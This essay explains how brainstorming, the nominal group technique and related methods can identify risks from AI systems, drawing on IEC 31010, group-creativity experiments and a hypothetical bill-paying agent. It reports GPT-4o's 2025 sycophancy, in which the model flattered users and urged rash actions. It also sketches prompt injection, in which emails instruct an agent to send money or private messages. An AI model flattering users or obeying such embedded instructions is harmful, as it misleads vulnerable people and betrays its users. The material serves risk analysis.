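# Brainstorming, nominal group technique and the Cindynic approach as ways of identifying AI risks

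## Why finding AI risks depends on asking people

Brainstorming, the nominal group technique and the Cindynic approach are procedures for getting people to name what could go wrong. Organisations use them in general risk management alongside checklists, fault diagrams and statistical models, and companies that build AI systems can use them too. A company cannot measure, test for or reduce a risk that nobody there has thought of. When a technology is new and has a short record of accidents, people have to think of most of the risks themselves, and the procedure for asking them affects which risks they list.

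### Identification, analysis and evaluation

Risk managers assess risk in three stages. In risk identification, they find and describe what could go wrong, where it would come from and what it would lead to. In risk analysis, they work out how likely those consequences are and how bad they would be. In risk evaluation, they compare the results with criteria set beforehand and decide whether to accept the risk or act on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) applies the same stages to frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks.

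In late April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release it.

Identifying this risk would have meant writing one entry on a list before launch: rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up ratings (the source) could make it too agreeable (the event), and a distressed user might then rely on it too much or act rashly with its encouragement (the consequence).

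Analysis would have estimated the size of the risk in that entry. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If one in ten thousand of them acted on bad encouragement, that would be 50,000 people a week. The one in ten thousand is invented, and analysis would try to replace it with a better estimate. Anthropic has since measured sycophancy in its own model, Claude, in conversations where people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of them overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage that Willison, who blogs about language models, quoted in May 2026. Those rates come from a different company's model a year later and shouldn't be applied to GPT‑4o, but they are the kind of number analysis needs. Anthropic could collect them only because someone had already decided that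 sycophancy was worth measuring.

In evaluation, the company decides whether it can accept the result. OpenAI made this decision twice. It first launched the update because trial users liked the model and only the unease of some expert testers counted against it. Three days after completing the release, it began to withdraw the update, and it then promised to treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

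### What records and tests leave out

Where accidents are common, an organisation can take much of its list of risks from its own records. AI developers have some records to consult, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incidents monitor. Ziosi and colleagues see two weaknesses in such sources. The first is that many of the databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that drew publicity rather than those that are most probable or most severe. The second is that a record of past incidents cannot contain the kinds that have not happened yet. Compulsory reporting would help only with the first. Records still work well as prompts, since a team that reads about the GPT‑4o episode, for example, can add it to its list.

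Developers can also sensibly start from published catalogues of AI risks. People compiled these catalogues by asking experts or reading what experts had written, so a developer who relies on one is still relying on human suggestions. Those suggestions are older and come from people who had not seen the developer's system.

Developers can test their models, but a test measures only what its designers chose to include. Before launch, OpenAI ran its datasets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, checked for harms that a malicious user could cause, had in-house experts try the model by hand, and ran a comparison with a small number of real users. The datasets and the user comparison gave good results, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. Ziosi and colleagues also stress that testing what a model can do is not the same as measuring risk. Someone still has to work out who would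 use the capability, in what setting, and to what effect.

OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers there were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. But sycophancy never made it onto the list of things to look for in hands-on testing, where some of the experts were more concerned about changes in tone and style. A few did report that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the numbers instead. It needed a way to collect ideas its staff already had and to decide what to do with a minority view, which a procedure that only produced more ideas would not have provided.

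Testing can also be open-ended. In red teaming, testers attack a model to see what fails, and OpenAI uses it partly to uncover new risks. Real use uncovers more, as when OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release. Both methods are valuable, but red teaming is itself a way of asking people, and learning from real use is low-risk only when the harm is reversible. OpenAI could restore the earlier model in about a day, but if a model helps someone build a weapon, restoring an earlier version may not undo the harm.

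Developers now treat identifying risks as a separate task, at least on paper. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has a separate heading for identifying systemic risks and refers to a variety of structured processes for doing so, but it leaves open which processes should count as structured.

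### The standard and its four methods

IEC 31010:2019, a guide to risk assessment techniques, is the obvious place to look for candidates. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prepared it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). IEC's *Risk management* (2019) is the second edition, which 44 of the 46 voting ISO members approved. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021), an identical national edition, describes about forty techniques in ten groups, with the uses, inputs, outputs, strengths and limitations of each.

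IEC 31010 lists the techniques within each group alphabetically. It states that it makes no recommendation about how well any technique works in any circumstance, and BSI, the British standards body, repeats this disclaimer on its page for the standard. A technique's inclusion therefore suggests that practitioners have found it useful somewhere, but it is weak evidence that the technique finds risks.

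IEC considers the techniques most useful where complexity is moderate and some information exists. For very novel problems, or where stakeholders hold strongly divergent views, it cautions that conventional analysis may not be useful or meaningful, and suggests using several techniques to get a partial understanding. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. IEC adds that any assessment will miss some risks, so an organisation also needs a way to detect emerging ones.

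Four of the techniques matter here.

- In brainstorming, a facilitator encourages a group to voice as many ideas as it can, with each person taking cues from the others. Criticism waits until afterwards.
- In the nominal group technique (NGT), people write down their ideas silently, read them out in turn, discuss them and then vote in private. The outcome is an agreed list with an order of priority.
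- In the Cindynic approach, whose name means the science of danger, an analyst interviews stakeholders about their goals, values, rules, data and models. The analyst then tabulates the gaps in each position, which the method calls deficits, and the divergences between stakeholders, which it calls dissonances.
- In the Delphi technique, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of what the others answered, and may revise their own answers. The organiser repeats the round until the panel agrees or opinions stop moving.

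The standard lists brainstorming, NGT and Delphi as techniques for eliciting views from stakeholders and experts, and the Cindynic approach as a technique for determining the sources, causes and drivers of risk. The separation makes sense because the techniques produce different kinds of results, although all of them depend on asking people. A brainstorm might identify a possible accident, such as "the model flatters a user in crisis". A Cindynic table might identify a condition that could lead to many accidents, such as "the product team and the safety team do not share the same goals".

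Standards Malaysia's edition also rates how far each technique applies to the stages of assessment:

| Method | Identifying risks | Analysing consequences | Analysing likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Strongly applicable | Applicable | Not applicable |
| NGT | Strongly applicable | Applicable | Applicable |
| Cindynic approach | Strongly applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
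| Delphi | Strongly applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

These ratings are rough. The last cell rules out Delphi for assessing likelihood, but the description of Delphi a few pages later includes reaching consensus on how likely future events are.

### How Koessler and Schuett chose among them

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), by Leonie Koessler and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the fullest attempt to sort the standard's techniques for AI. Koessler and Schuett wrote it for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They were concerned with catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

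They collected more than a hundred techniques, starting with IEC 31010 and adding others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They removed techniques that deal only with risks to the business, neglect improbable disasters or are meant to keep people reliable at routine tasks, along with many that engineers had devised for hardware failures. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that handle complex interactions, combine different people's viewpoints and give insight into future developments. Where several were very similar, they kept one.

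The pair selected ten techniques and "strongly recommended" only three of them: Delphi, risk taxonomies and risk matrices. They listed brainstorming, NGT and the Cindynic approach in an appendix of techniques not selected, with a short reason for each. Those reasons concern overlap with other techniques and how the methods compare with Delphi, rather than the grounds for exclusion just listed.

They wrote that brainstorming is already included in many other techniques. That is true of the techniques they selected. Causal mapping, in which a group draws a web of causes and effects, starts with a brainstorm, and scenario analysis can consist of little else. This justifies leaving brainstorming off a list of separate tools, but it doesn't make brainstorming unimportant. If groups that talk together miss risks, every technique that includes a brainstorm may miss them too.

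They judged NGT somewhat similar to Delphi but not fully anonymous, and most useful for making decisions about risks, which they count as part of the later step of treating them. The comparison with Delphi is fair for the usual form of NGT, in which people read out their own ideas, though the standard allows members to give ideas to the facilitator anonymously where some voices carry more weight, and the vote is private anyway. Their view that NGT is most useful for decisions is harder to reconcile with the standard, which rates it strongly applicable to identifying risks and states that it produces more ideas than brainstorming. Experiments are needed to test whether it does, and whether full anonymity adds anything.

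They also compared the Cindynic approach to Delphi, and found that it is much less established and that stakeholders don't exchange their reasoning. IEC 31010 also notes that industry has only recently begun to use the method. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the method fails. The lack of exchange is a real difference, but whether it is a weakness depends on the purpose. Experts who read each other's reasons may correct their mistakes, but their views may also converge, which would leave fewer differences to record for a method meant to record them.

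Another problem with the comparison is that Koessler and Schuett recommend Delphi for risk analysis, to estimate how likely key risks are, whereas the three methods they left out are candidates for the earlier job of listing the risks. The evidence they cite concerns the accuracy of forecasts, and a procedure could be excellent at estimating the probability of a known risk but mediocre at finding unknown ones. Their reasons for leaving out the three methods are best read as claims that evidence could support or overturn. They gave those reasons in a single column of a table, in a paper that had a hundred other techniques to cover.

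### Four yardsticks

Testing those claims requires some idea of what a good method would achieve. Four yardsticks cover most of what is in dispute.

Coverage is the share of existing risks that a list contains. It is the quality that matters most at the identification stage and the hardest to measure, because nobody has a complete list to compare against. According to IEC 31010, for example, it is difficult to show that a brainstorming session has been comprehensive. People usually count ideas instead, but the count is an imperfect substitute, since fifty variations on one danger cover fewer risks than ten different dangers.

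Contributions are independent to the extent that people share what they know before hearing from anyone else. Ten people who have just listened to the head of research may amount to only two or three independent sources. Anonymity, silent writing and separate interviews are meant to keep contributions independent.

Quality of judgement is how well people rate, rank or assign probabilities to the entries on the list. Researchers can compare estimates for near-term questions with what happened. They may have no such check for a catastrophe without precedent, and then they have to judge a method by its results on easier questions.

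Treatment of disagreement means how a method handles people who dissent. The group can persuade them to change their minds, average their answers with everyone else's, outvote them, or record what they think and why. The standard's description of Delphi notes that a panellist who keeps giving a minority answer round after round may have important information. OpenAI's uneasy testers were in that position in April 2025.

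No method is likely to do best on all four, because some of them conflict. For example, letting experts read one another's reasons may improve their estimates, but they no longer judge independently afterward.

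## Brainstorming: the rules, and why talking groups produce fewer ideas

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, coined the word "brainstorming" in his 1953 book *Applied Imagination*. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, trace his method to two principles. People should put off judging ideas, because fear of criticism makes them keep their wildest suggestions to themselves. They should also aim for quantity, because a long list is more likely to have something good on it. Osborn turned these principles into four rules:

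- Produce as many ideas as possible.
- Welcome wild ideas.
- Combine and improve on what others have suggested.
- Don't criticise.

He also predicted that if people follow the rules, the average person can think up "twice as many ideas" in a group as alone. This prediction is separate from the rules, since someone working alone can also aim for quantity and postpone criticism. Psychologists began testing it in 1958, and it has turned out to be wrong for groups that talk.

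### A session about an agent that pays bills

Suppose a company is about to release an AI agent that reads customers' email, answers some of it and pays their invoices from a linked bank account. The facilitator first writes the question. "What are the risks of our agent?" is so broad that people may not know where to start. "How could a customer be worse off a month after connecting the agent?" is easier to answer, and it covers more than lost money. The facilitator then invites people who know different things, such as the engineer who built the payment function, a security specialist, a lawyer, someone from customer support and a bookkeeper who handles invoices.

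The facilitator reads out the rules, sets a limit of perhaps thirty minutes and asks for ideas. People speak one at a time. The engineer suggests that the agent might pay the same invoice twice. That reminds the bookkeeper of fraudsters who bill companies for goods nobody ordered, and the agent might pay those bills too. The security specialist builds on this, suggesting that an email could instruct the agent to forward the customer's password-reset messages to a stranger. A recorder writes each idea on a board in the speaker's own words. When someone objects that the bank would stop a fake invoice, the facilitator notes that there may be a safeguard and moves on.

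Ideas usually dry up after a while, so the facilitator keeps some prompts in reserve, such as "What happens while the customer is on holiday?" or "What could a jealous ex-partner do with this?" The group criticises ideas only when the time is up. It then merges duplicates, removes anything impossible and rewrites each remaining idea as a source, an event and a consequence, leaving estimates of likelihood for later.

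### HAZID and SWIFT

In an unstructured session, the list of risks depends on where the conversation happens to go. Three people in a row may think of fraud, while nobody thinks of the agent sending a salary spreadsheet to the wrong person. In 2019, Kokotajlo and Wei brainstormed a list of sources of existential risk from AI, which Koessler and Schuett describe as "extensive but unstructured". To give a brainstorm more structure, Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method, in which people start from a bad outcome, repeatedly ask how it might occur, and draw the answers as a diagram.

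Engineers also use two kinds of workshop that prompt the group more systematically. HAZID (hazard identification) is common in industries such as oil and gas, where teams often hold it early in a design. The team divides the system into parts. For each part, the leader goes through a list of hazard categories, and the team names what could go wrong in each category, along with the causes, consequences and existing safeguards. A recorder enters the answers in a worksheet. For the agent, the parts might be reading mail, sending mail, approving payments and keeping records, and the categories might include fraud, leaks of private data, lost connections and user error.

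SWIFT, the structured "what if?" technique, is lighter. The facilitator combines guide words, such as "timing" or "amount", with questions that begin "what if?" or "how could?", and the participants add questions of their own. IEC 31010 classes SWIFT as a technique for identifying risk and not, like brainstorming, for eliciting views, although a SWIFT workshop is largely a brainstorm with prompts. Here are three prompts applied to the agent:

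| Guide word | Question | Possible entry on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | What if the customer cancels an order after the agent has read the invoice? | The agent pays for goods that will never arrive, and the customer has to chase a refund. |
| Amount | What if a German supplier writes "1.250 euros", meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty? | The agent pays one euro twenty-five, and the supplier cuts the customer off. |
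| Instruction | What if an email tells the agent what to do? | A stranger gets the agent to send money or private messages. |

Prompts only direct attention to topics that somebody thought to include, so a team that borrowed its guide words from a chemical plant would probably have to add the last one itself. Whether SWIFT finds the same hazards as other methods is a separate question. In both HAZID and SWIFT, people still speak one at a time, as they do in ordinary brainstorming.

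### Talking groups against pooled individuals

Taylor, Berry and Block were the first to test Osborn's prediction, in 1958. They had some people brainstorm in groups of four for twelve minutes and others brainstorm alone for the same time. They then merged the lists of four people who had worked alone, counting each idea only once. The merged lists contained nearly twice as many ideas as the groups produced.

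Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, collected 22 experiments of this kind. Individuals whose ideas were pooled outperformed talking groups in 18 of them. The other four, which all used groups of two, showed no difference.

One of the 22 took place inside a company. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, studied 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M. Each person worked on some problems alone and on others in a group of four. The groups again produced fewer ideas.

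### Free riding, fear and waiting

Diehl and Stroebe wanted to know why groups did worse, and ran four experiments to compare three explanations.

Free riding means leaving the work to others. People may do this when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when they think the group will manage without them. Diehl and Stroebe asked 48 German schoolboys for ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. They told half the boys that they would assess each person's ideas, and the other half that they would assess only the combined output of four people. Expecting personal assessment raised the average from 24 ideas to 32 in groups, and from 65 to 84 among pooled individuals. This suggests that free riding occurs. But groups that expected personal assessment still produced only half as many ideas as pooled individuals who expected collective assessment.

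People may still fear evaluation when the rules forbid criticism, because they can worry about what others are thinking. To test this, Diehl and Stroebe had 36 psychology students brainstorm alone. They told some that judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and others that their fellow students would later watch a video of the session. Students who expected an audience produced fewer ideas than those who did not. The reduction ranged from about a third to just over half, depending on the topic and the kind of audience.

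So fear can reduce output, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. If fear was already holding groups back, an added threat of evaluation should have reduced output more for people working alone than for people in groups. In a further experiment, Diehl and Stroebe found no significant difference of this kind. But that experiment had only two groups in each of its eight conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

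Production blocking is the loss of ideas caused by having to wait while others speak. Diehl and Stroebe could not remove waiting from a conversation, so they tested its effect by making some people who worked alone wait too. They asked 60 students, in sets of four, how Germany could reduce unemployment. Some sat together as usual. Others sat in separate rooms with a panel of lights showing when any of the other three was speaking, and some of these had to stay silent until all the lights were off.

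| Condition | Had to wait? | Heard the others? | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking group | Yes | Yes | 56 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Separate rooms, lights only | Yes | No | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | No | No | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | No | No | 106 |

Having to wait cut the output of people who were otherwise working alone by about half. Each condition had only three sets of students, but the difference is very large. *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking on the Performance of Brainstorming* (1992) supports the same explanation. In that experiment with 171 students in groups of three, less blocking led to significantly more ideas, while evaluation by outsiders had no significant adverse effect.

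Mullen, Johnson and Salas reached a different view of the causes in a 1991 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. They confirmed that groups did worse in both quantity and quality. The loss was greater in larger groups, when an experimenter was present, when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down, and when the people in the comparison group were alone rather than working separately in the same room. They thought this pattern fitted social explanations, such as anxiety about being watched, better than it fitted blocking, and did not fit free riding at all.

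Critics objected that only a few studies had varied any given cause, and that Diehl and Stroebe had manipulated the causes directly. This objection seems right. Larger groups bring both more waiting and more onlookers, so their greater loss of ideas doesn't show which of the two matters. The experiment with the lights changed the waiting and kept other conditions much the same. The meta-analysis is still a useful warning that an authority figure in the room may increase the loss of ideas.

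### What waiting does, and why people don't notice

Lack of speaking time is not a good explanation for why groups produce fewer ideas. In the unemployment experiment, talk filled only 73% of the groups' sessions, and Diehl and Stroebe observed that groups generally ran out of ideas before the end. Distraction by other people's ideas is not a good explanation either, because the students who had lights but no earphones also produced few ideas.

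Diehl and Stroebe offered two other possibilities. The first is that short-term memory can hold only a few ideas, so someone holding on to one while waiting to speak may not develop the next. *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity* sets out a fuller theory along these lines, in which the loss comes from interference with how people search their memories for ideas. The second is that motivation differs, since someone alone in a quiet room for fifteen minutes may feel obliged to keep producing ideas, whereas someone in a group can relax and let others fill the silence. The experiment with the lights doesn't show how much each contributes.

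Despite this, Rietzschel and Nijstad report that people in North America, Western Europe and Japan believe groups are better at brainstorming than individuals. Stroebe and Diehl, in a later review, call this an "illusion of group effectivity". The unemployment experiment offers one way it might arise. Four students working alone produced 106 different ideas between them, or about 27 each, while a talking group produced 56. A member of that group therefore saw a list about twice as long as the one they would probably have written alone, so Osborn seemed to be right. They could not see the 106 ideas that the same four people might have produced separately. Group sessions may also feel easier, since no one person is to blame for a silence.

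### Writing, typing and working alone first

If waiting is the main problem, the remedy is to let everyone record ideas at once. In brainwriting, people write ideas on paper and pass them on so that others can read them and add more. In electronic brainstorming, they type at the same time and read one another's ideas on a screen. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that the loss disappears with these methods, and that reading other people's ideas can prompt ones that nobody would otherwise have had. Giving people notepads may help in an ordinary meeting too. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1974 experiment in which groups of three produced more ideas when each member wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a recorder.

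Electronic brainstorming is more useful in larger groups. In a thirty-minute conversation, four people can speak for an average of seven and a half minutes each, but twelve people get only two and a half. Bouchard and Hare (1970), as cited by Diehl and Stroebe, found that talking groups fell further behind pooled individuals as their size rose from five to seven to nine. People who type do not have to take turns, and each extra person gives the others more ideas to read. *Group Size Effects in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis and Williams, 2008) analyses 21 articles on spoken and electronic groups. In a 1993 experiment by Dennis and Valacich, electronic groups of twelve produced more ideas than twelve pooled individuals, but groups of six did not outperform six pooled individuals. A company with four specialists may therefore do about as well by merging four separate lists as by using the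 software.

Stroebe and Diehl reviewed the remedies for blocking and concluded that even the most successful only made people in groups as productive as they would have been alone. Large electronic groups are an exception.

Another option is to alternate solitary and group work. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) tested this in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* with 44 students from a product design course, all trained in generating ideas. The students invented products for sports shops and for student rooms. In one arrangement, four people worked together for thirty minutes. In the other, called the hybrid, they worked alone for ten minutes and then together for twenty. Every student tried both.

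The hybrid groups averaged 28 ideas and the teams 12. Separate panels then rated each idea from 1 to 10 for business value and for how likely they would be to buy the product. The five best ideas from each hybrid group averaged 6.0 for business value, compared with 5.2 for the teams.

The hybrid groups lost most of this advantage when they chose five favourites from their own ideas. Their choices averaged 4.6, about the same as the teams' choices and no better than the average of all the ideas they had produced. Their choices scored higher than the teams' on the other measure, likelihood of purchase, but were again only about average for their own list. Rietzschel and Nijstad describe similar results elsewhere, with groups tending to prefer feasible ideas to original ones and sometimes choosing no better than chance.

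The finding that people who start alone produce more ideas fits decades of other experiments, but it is less certain that their ideas are better. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From* describes an earlier version of the research in which the three researchers reported the opposite, that teams "significantly" outperformed the hybrid at producing the best ideas.

The evidence on facilitators is more indirect. A facilitator can make people take turns in a fixed order and say "pass" if they have nothing to add. Bouchard tried this in 1972, and his groups produced more ideas, which Diehl and Stroebe attribute to less free riding. But as long as people speak aloud, they have to wait for each other, and no facilitator can change that. A facilitator who is also someone's manager and writes names beside the ideas may make people more afraid to speak. The most useful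 thing a facilitator can do is probably to have everyone write ideas on paper in silence for ten minutes.

### Other purposes, and the quality of ideas

Some defenders of brainstorming argue that psychologists have been measuring the wrong thing. *Brainstorming Groups in Context*, Sutton and Hargadon's study of the design firm IDEO, describes six consequences of its sessions that don't show up in a count of ideas. According to Rietzschel and Nijstad, organisations may, for example, want sessions to introduce employees to unfamiliar ideas, show them who knows what, be enjoyable and impress clients. Northern Illinois University's *Study identifies hidden benefits of brainstorming* reports that groups became more cohesive when they aimed for quantity and built on one another's ideas. The researchers think this cohesion could help a team accept and carry out a plan.

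Only some of these benefits help to find hazards. Learning who knows what might have helped OpenAI get its staff's worries about sycophancy onto its testing list. Impressing clients doesn't add hazards to such a list. A more cohesive team may be better at fixing problems, but cohesion can also make people reluctant to voice doubts.

The defenders also argue that a longer list may not contain more good ideas, and the evidence on this is mixed. In their experiment with schoolboys, Diehl and Stroebe counted an idea as good if it scored well for both originality and feasibility. Among boys who expected personal assessment, pooled individuals produced 13 good ideas and groups produced 3, while average quality did not differ. *Does quantity generate quality?* (2005) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the number of ideas and their quality across 69 groups. But Diehl and Stroebe found no consistent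 pattern in earlier studies that had counted good or original ideas.

Quality also means something different for hazards. A company designing a product needs one excellent idea, but a company assessing its agent needs every serious danger on the list, because any it misses may still happen. This makes quantity more important, as long as the extra entries are different dangers and not five versions of invoice fraud. Poor selection is also easier to avoid, because the team doesn't have to choose five favourites at the identification stage and can keep strange entries until it has analysed them.

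### Can results from students apply to safety experts?

Many experiments on brainstorming used students, and some of the tasks were silly, such as saying what would happen if everybody had an extra thumb on each hand, or listing uses for an object. The results may not apply to security specialists discussing a payment system.

There are good reasons to think the basic result carries over. Unemployment is a serious topic, and the scientists and advertising staff at 3M were not students. Before running their own experiments with executives and students, Lewis, Sadosky and Connolly reviewed the evidence and found little solid support for the view that groups do better than pooled individuals (*Effectiveness of Group Brainstorming in Engineering Problem Solving*). Experts also have to wait while their colleagues speak, and nothing suggests that expertise gives them much more room in short-term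 memory.

Some of the other causes could be stronger among experts. Diehl and Stroebe thought free riding was limited in their experiments because suggesting ideas took little effort. Working out how an attacker might combine two features of an agent takes much more effort, so members have more reason to leave it to someone else. Experts may also intimidate one another. In a 1969 study by Collaros and Anderson, groups produced the fewest ideas when each member believed that all the others had experience of such groups, and these members also reported feeling more inhibited. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that they may instead have felt that the group didn't need them, which could also happen on a panel of specialists.

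But the gap may also be smaller for hazards, because they have to fit the facts about a system, whereas uses for an object can be almost anything. In an experiment where people had to work out a hidden rule, the advantage of pooled individuals shrank when there was a lot of accumulated evidence to consider. An expert team reviewing a detailed design might be in a similar position.

Experts also know different things, and some accidents can be foreseen only by combining what two of them know. The security specialist may know that an email can give the agent instructions, and the engineer may know that payments under a certain amount need no confirmation. Neither fact is necessarily alarming alone, but together they suggest that a stranger could drain an account in small payments. Experts who write separate lists and then pool them might never connect the two facts. Girotra and colleagues found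 that building on the previous idea did not improve quality, but they measured building by how similar consecutive ideas were, which would miss this kind of connection. Rietzschel and Nijstad cite other research in which groups that actively combined and built on ideas outperformed groups that didn't.

This is a reason to let experts talk, but not to start with discussion. If the specialist and the engineer each write their own list first, both facts are already on paper when the discussion begins. Silent writing takes only ten minutes, so it is worth doing even if the experiments exaggerate how many ideas experts lose by talking.

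## Nominal group technique: silent writing, turns, discussion and a private vote

The nominal group technique (NGT) starts with this kind of silent writing. Stephenson (1978), in *An Empirical Test of the Nominal Group Technique*, dates the technique to 1968, when André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed it at the University of Wisconsin. They published the procedure in 1971 in *A Group Process Model for Problem Identification and Program Planning*. According to *Ideometrics*, an overview of ways to generate and rank ideas, the technique was meant to include everyone and keep outspoken people from dominating.

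The name comes from the silent writing stage, when people sit in one room but are a group in name only. NGT differs from merging the lists of people who never meet because its participants talk to each other later.

### The steps, and what each one costs

Suppose the company with the bill-paying agent runs an NGT session. It invites the five people from the brainstorm, plus a product manager and a fraud investigator, making a typical group of seven. *Challenges for first contact physiotherapists' managing sickness absence*, which used an online version of NGT, reports that groups usually have 5 to 12 people and sessions usually last one and a half to six hours.

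The facilitator reads out the question about how a customer could end up worse off, and everyone writes answers for ten minutes without speaking. This prevents production blocking, because nobody has to wait for anyone else. It also stops the first speaker from setting the topic. However, nobody hears anything that could jog their memory, and several people will probably write down the same obvious risks. Silent writing also puts people who don't write easily in the language of the meeting at a disadvantage.

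Next, each person reads out one idea, and the recorder writes it where everyone can see it, without any discussion. The group keeps taking turns until everyone has read out their whole list, and people can add new ideas prompted by what others have said. Taking one idea per turn stops someone with fifteen ideas from filling the board before someone with two has spoken. It also makes it harder for people to leave the work to others. Delbecq and colleagues, quoted in *Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* (2026), thought this "rather mechanical format" turned every member into a participant by the second or third round.

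People have to wait their turn during this step, but they shouldn't forget their ideas, which are already on paper. The main drawback is the time it takes. If seven people bring eight ideas each and each idea takes half a minute, the reading lasts 28 minutes. Reading aloud also reduces candour, because someone who has written "our manager will ignore complaints about this" can leave it out without anyone knowing.

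The group then goes through the board and asks what each entry means. The bookkeeper may not know that "prompt injection" refers to text, such as a line in an email, that the agent mistakes for an instruction. When the security specialist explains it, the engineer may connect it to small payments being made without confirmation, a link that separate lists could miss. But a request for an explanation can turn into an argument about whether the risk is real, and confident and senior people then regain the influence they lost during the silent writing.

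While clarifying the entries, the members also merge duplicates to keep the list readable and avoid splitting the vote. If "fake invoices" and "bills for goods nobody ordered" both stay on the board, people who share one worry may divide their points between them, and a lesser risk could finish above both. But it is easy to merge too much. An agent might pay a fake invoice because the invoice looks real, or because a hidden instruction tells it to pay. The customer loses the same money, but the company needs a different safeguard for each, and a single entry for "payment fraud" would hide this.

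In *Generating a consensus on an undergraduate curriculum for paediatric caries management*, a plan for a dental education study, panellists can group similar contributions only if everyone agrees, and the facilitator gives no direction. This is a good rule, and a company could also keep the original wordings under each merged entry.

Finally, each person chooses a few entries and ranks them on a ballot. The facilitator converts the ranks into points and adds them up. The private vote makes it harder for people to copy their manager's choices, and it prevents a chair from announcing an agreement that doesn't exist. But voters don't give reasons on the ballot, so the facilitator can't tell whether someone chose an entry because they had seen the accident happen or just because the wording was memorable.

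### Whether to discuss before voting

Practitioners don't all follow the same steps. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, describes three versions. In the shortest, the group goes from reading out ideas to voting, and people may speak only to explain an idea. A longer version adds a discussion before the vote, in which the group may evaluate ideas and remove some. The longest has a vote, a discussion and a second vote. For groups of 20 or more, Burton suggests working in subgroups of 7 to 10 up to the first vote and then bringing everyone together.

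The second vote is supposed to let people benefit from what they learn in the discussion without being swayed too much. Burton tested this with students who were suggesting ways to improve campus parking. The first session, with 41 students, ran normally. In the second, with 28, Burton secretly asked two students to criticise two ideas that had middling scores. Those ideas fell from fifth and sixth in the first vote to eighth and ninth in the second vote. In the first session, they had finished third and fifth.

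Burton also timed the discussion of each idea. On average, an idea gained about 3 points for every minute of favourable discussion and lost nearly 5 for every minute of criticism. Burton concluded that dropping the discussion might be best, especially when the chief executive or other high-status people are present.

That seems too strong a conclusion from one session with two planted critics. People should change their votes if the lawyer points out that a safeguard already exists, and a group that never talks can't combine what its members know. But the students criticised those ideas because Burton told them to, and the scores still fell, so a drop in points after a discussion is poor evidence that a risk is small. A company that votes twice can keep both sets of scores and look again at any entry that fell sharply. If it votes only once, it should at least not let the group delete entries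 during the discussion.

### Who can see whose contribution

In the usual form of NGT, people know who suggested each idea and who defended or attacked it, but not who voted for it. For identifying risks, the ideas matter more than the votes, and a secret ballot does little to help if an employee is too afraid to suggest a danger in the first place.

A company can fix this by having people hand in their ideas unsigned, which the international standard allows. The facilitator collects and shuffles the sheets, then reads them out or shows them on a screen. *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, a study about older people who take many medicines, did something similar online. The organisers gave each participant an identification code and a link to a workbook. They showed all the written responses on a shared screen without names, and participants then took turns to comment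 on each topic. Participants also voted anonymously, and anyone who voted "no" could add a reason.

Unsigned ideas are harder to clarify, since an author who explains an entry aloud gives up their anonymity. Codes can help, because the facilitator can send a question to the person behind a code and pass on the answer. In a small group, people may still guess the author. If only one of the seven knows how the payment system works, the others can tell who wrote an entry about a flaw in it. The facilitator also gains power, because people may not notice, or may not want to complain, if their entry is reworded or left out. The group can reduce that risk by numbering the sheets and checking that every number appears on the board.

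*Documentless Assessments Using Nominal Group Interviews* describes a version in which the vote comes before the discussion and is not private. People answer each question by choosing a card and placing it face down. They turn all the cards over at the same moment, so nobody can copy a colleague's vote, and each person then has to explain their choice to the group.

| Version | Who knows whose idea it is? | Who knows whose vote it is? |
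|---|---|---|
| Usual NGT | Everyone | Nobody |
| Unsigned ideas | Nobody, unless they guess | Nobody |
| Cards turned over together | Everyone hears each person's explanation | Everyone, once all have voted |

The cards suit a group that trusts its managers and wants to hear reasons, but unsigned ideas are better when a risk might embarrass someone present.

### Counting the votes

Burton describes a common scoring scheme in which each person picks five ideas and gives them 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. A smaller example with three choices is easier to follow. Suppose the seven people have these risks on the board, among others:

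- A: the agent pays a fake invoice.
- B: the agent forwards private messages to a stranger.
- C: the agent misreads a number and pays the wrong amount.
- D: the agent pays the same invoice twice.
- E: an attacker tampers with the company's software update and makes every customer's agent pay the attacker on the same day.

Each person gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. Four people rank A, B, C, and the other three rank C, B, D.

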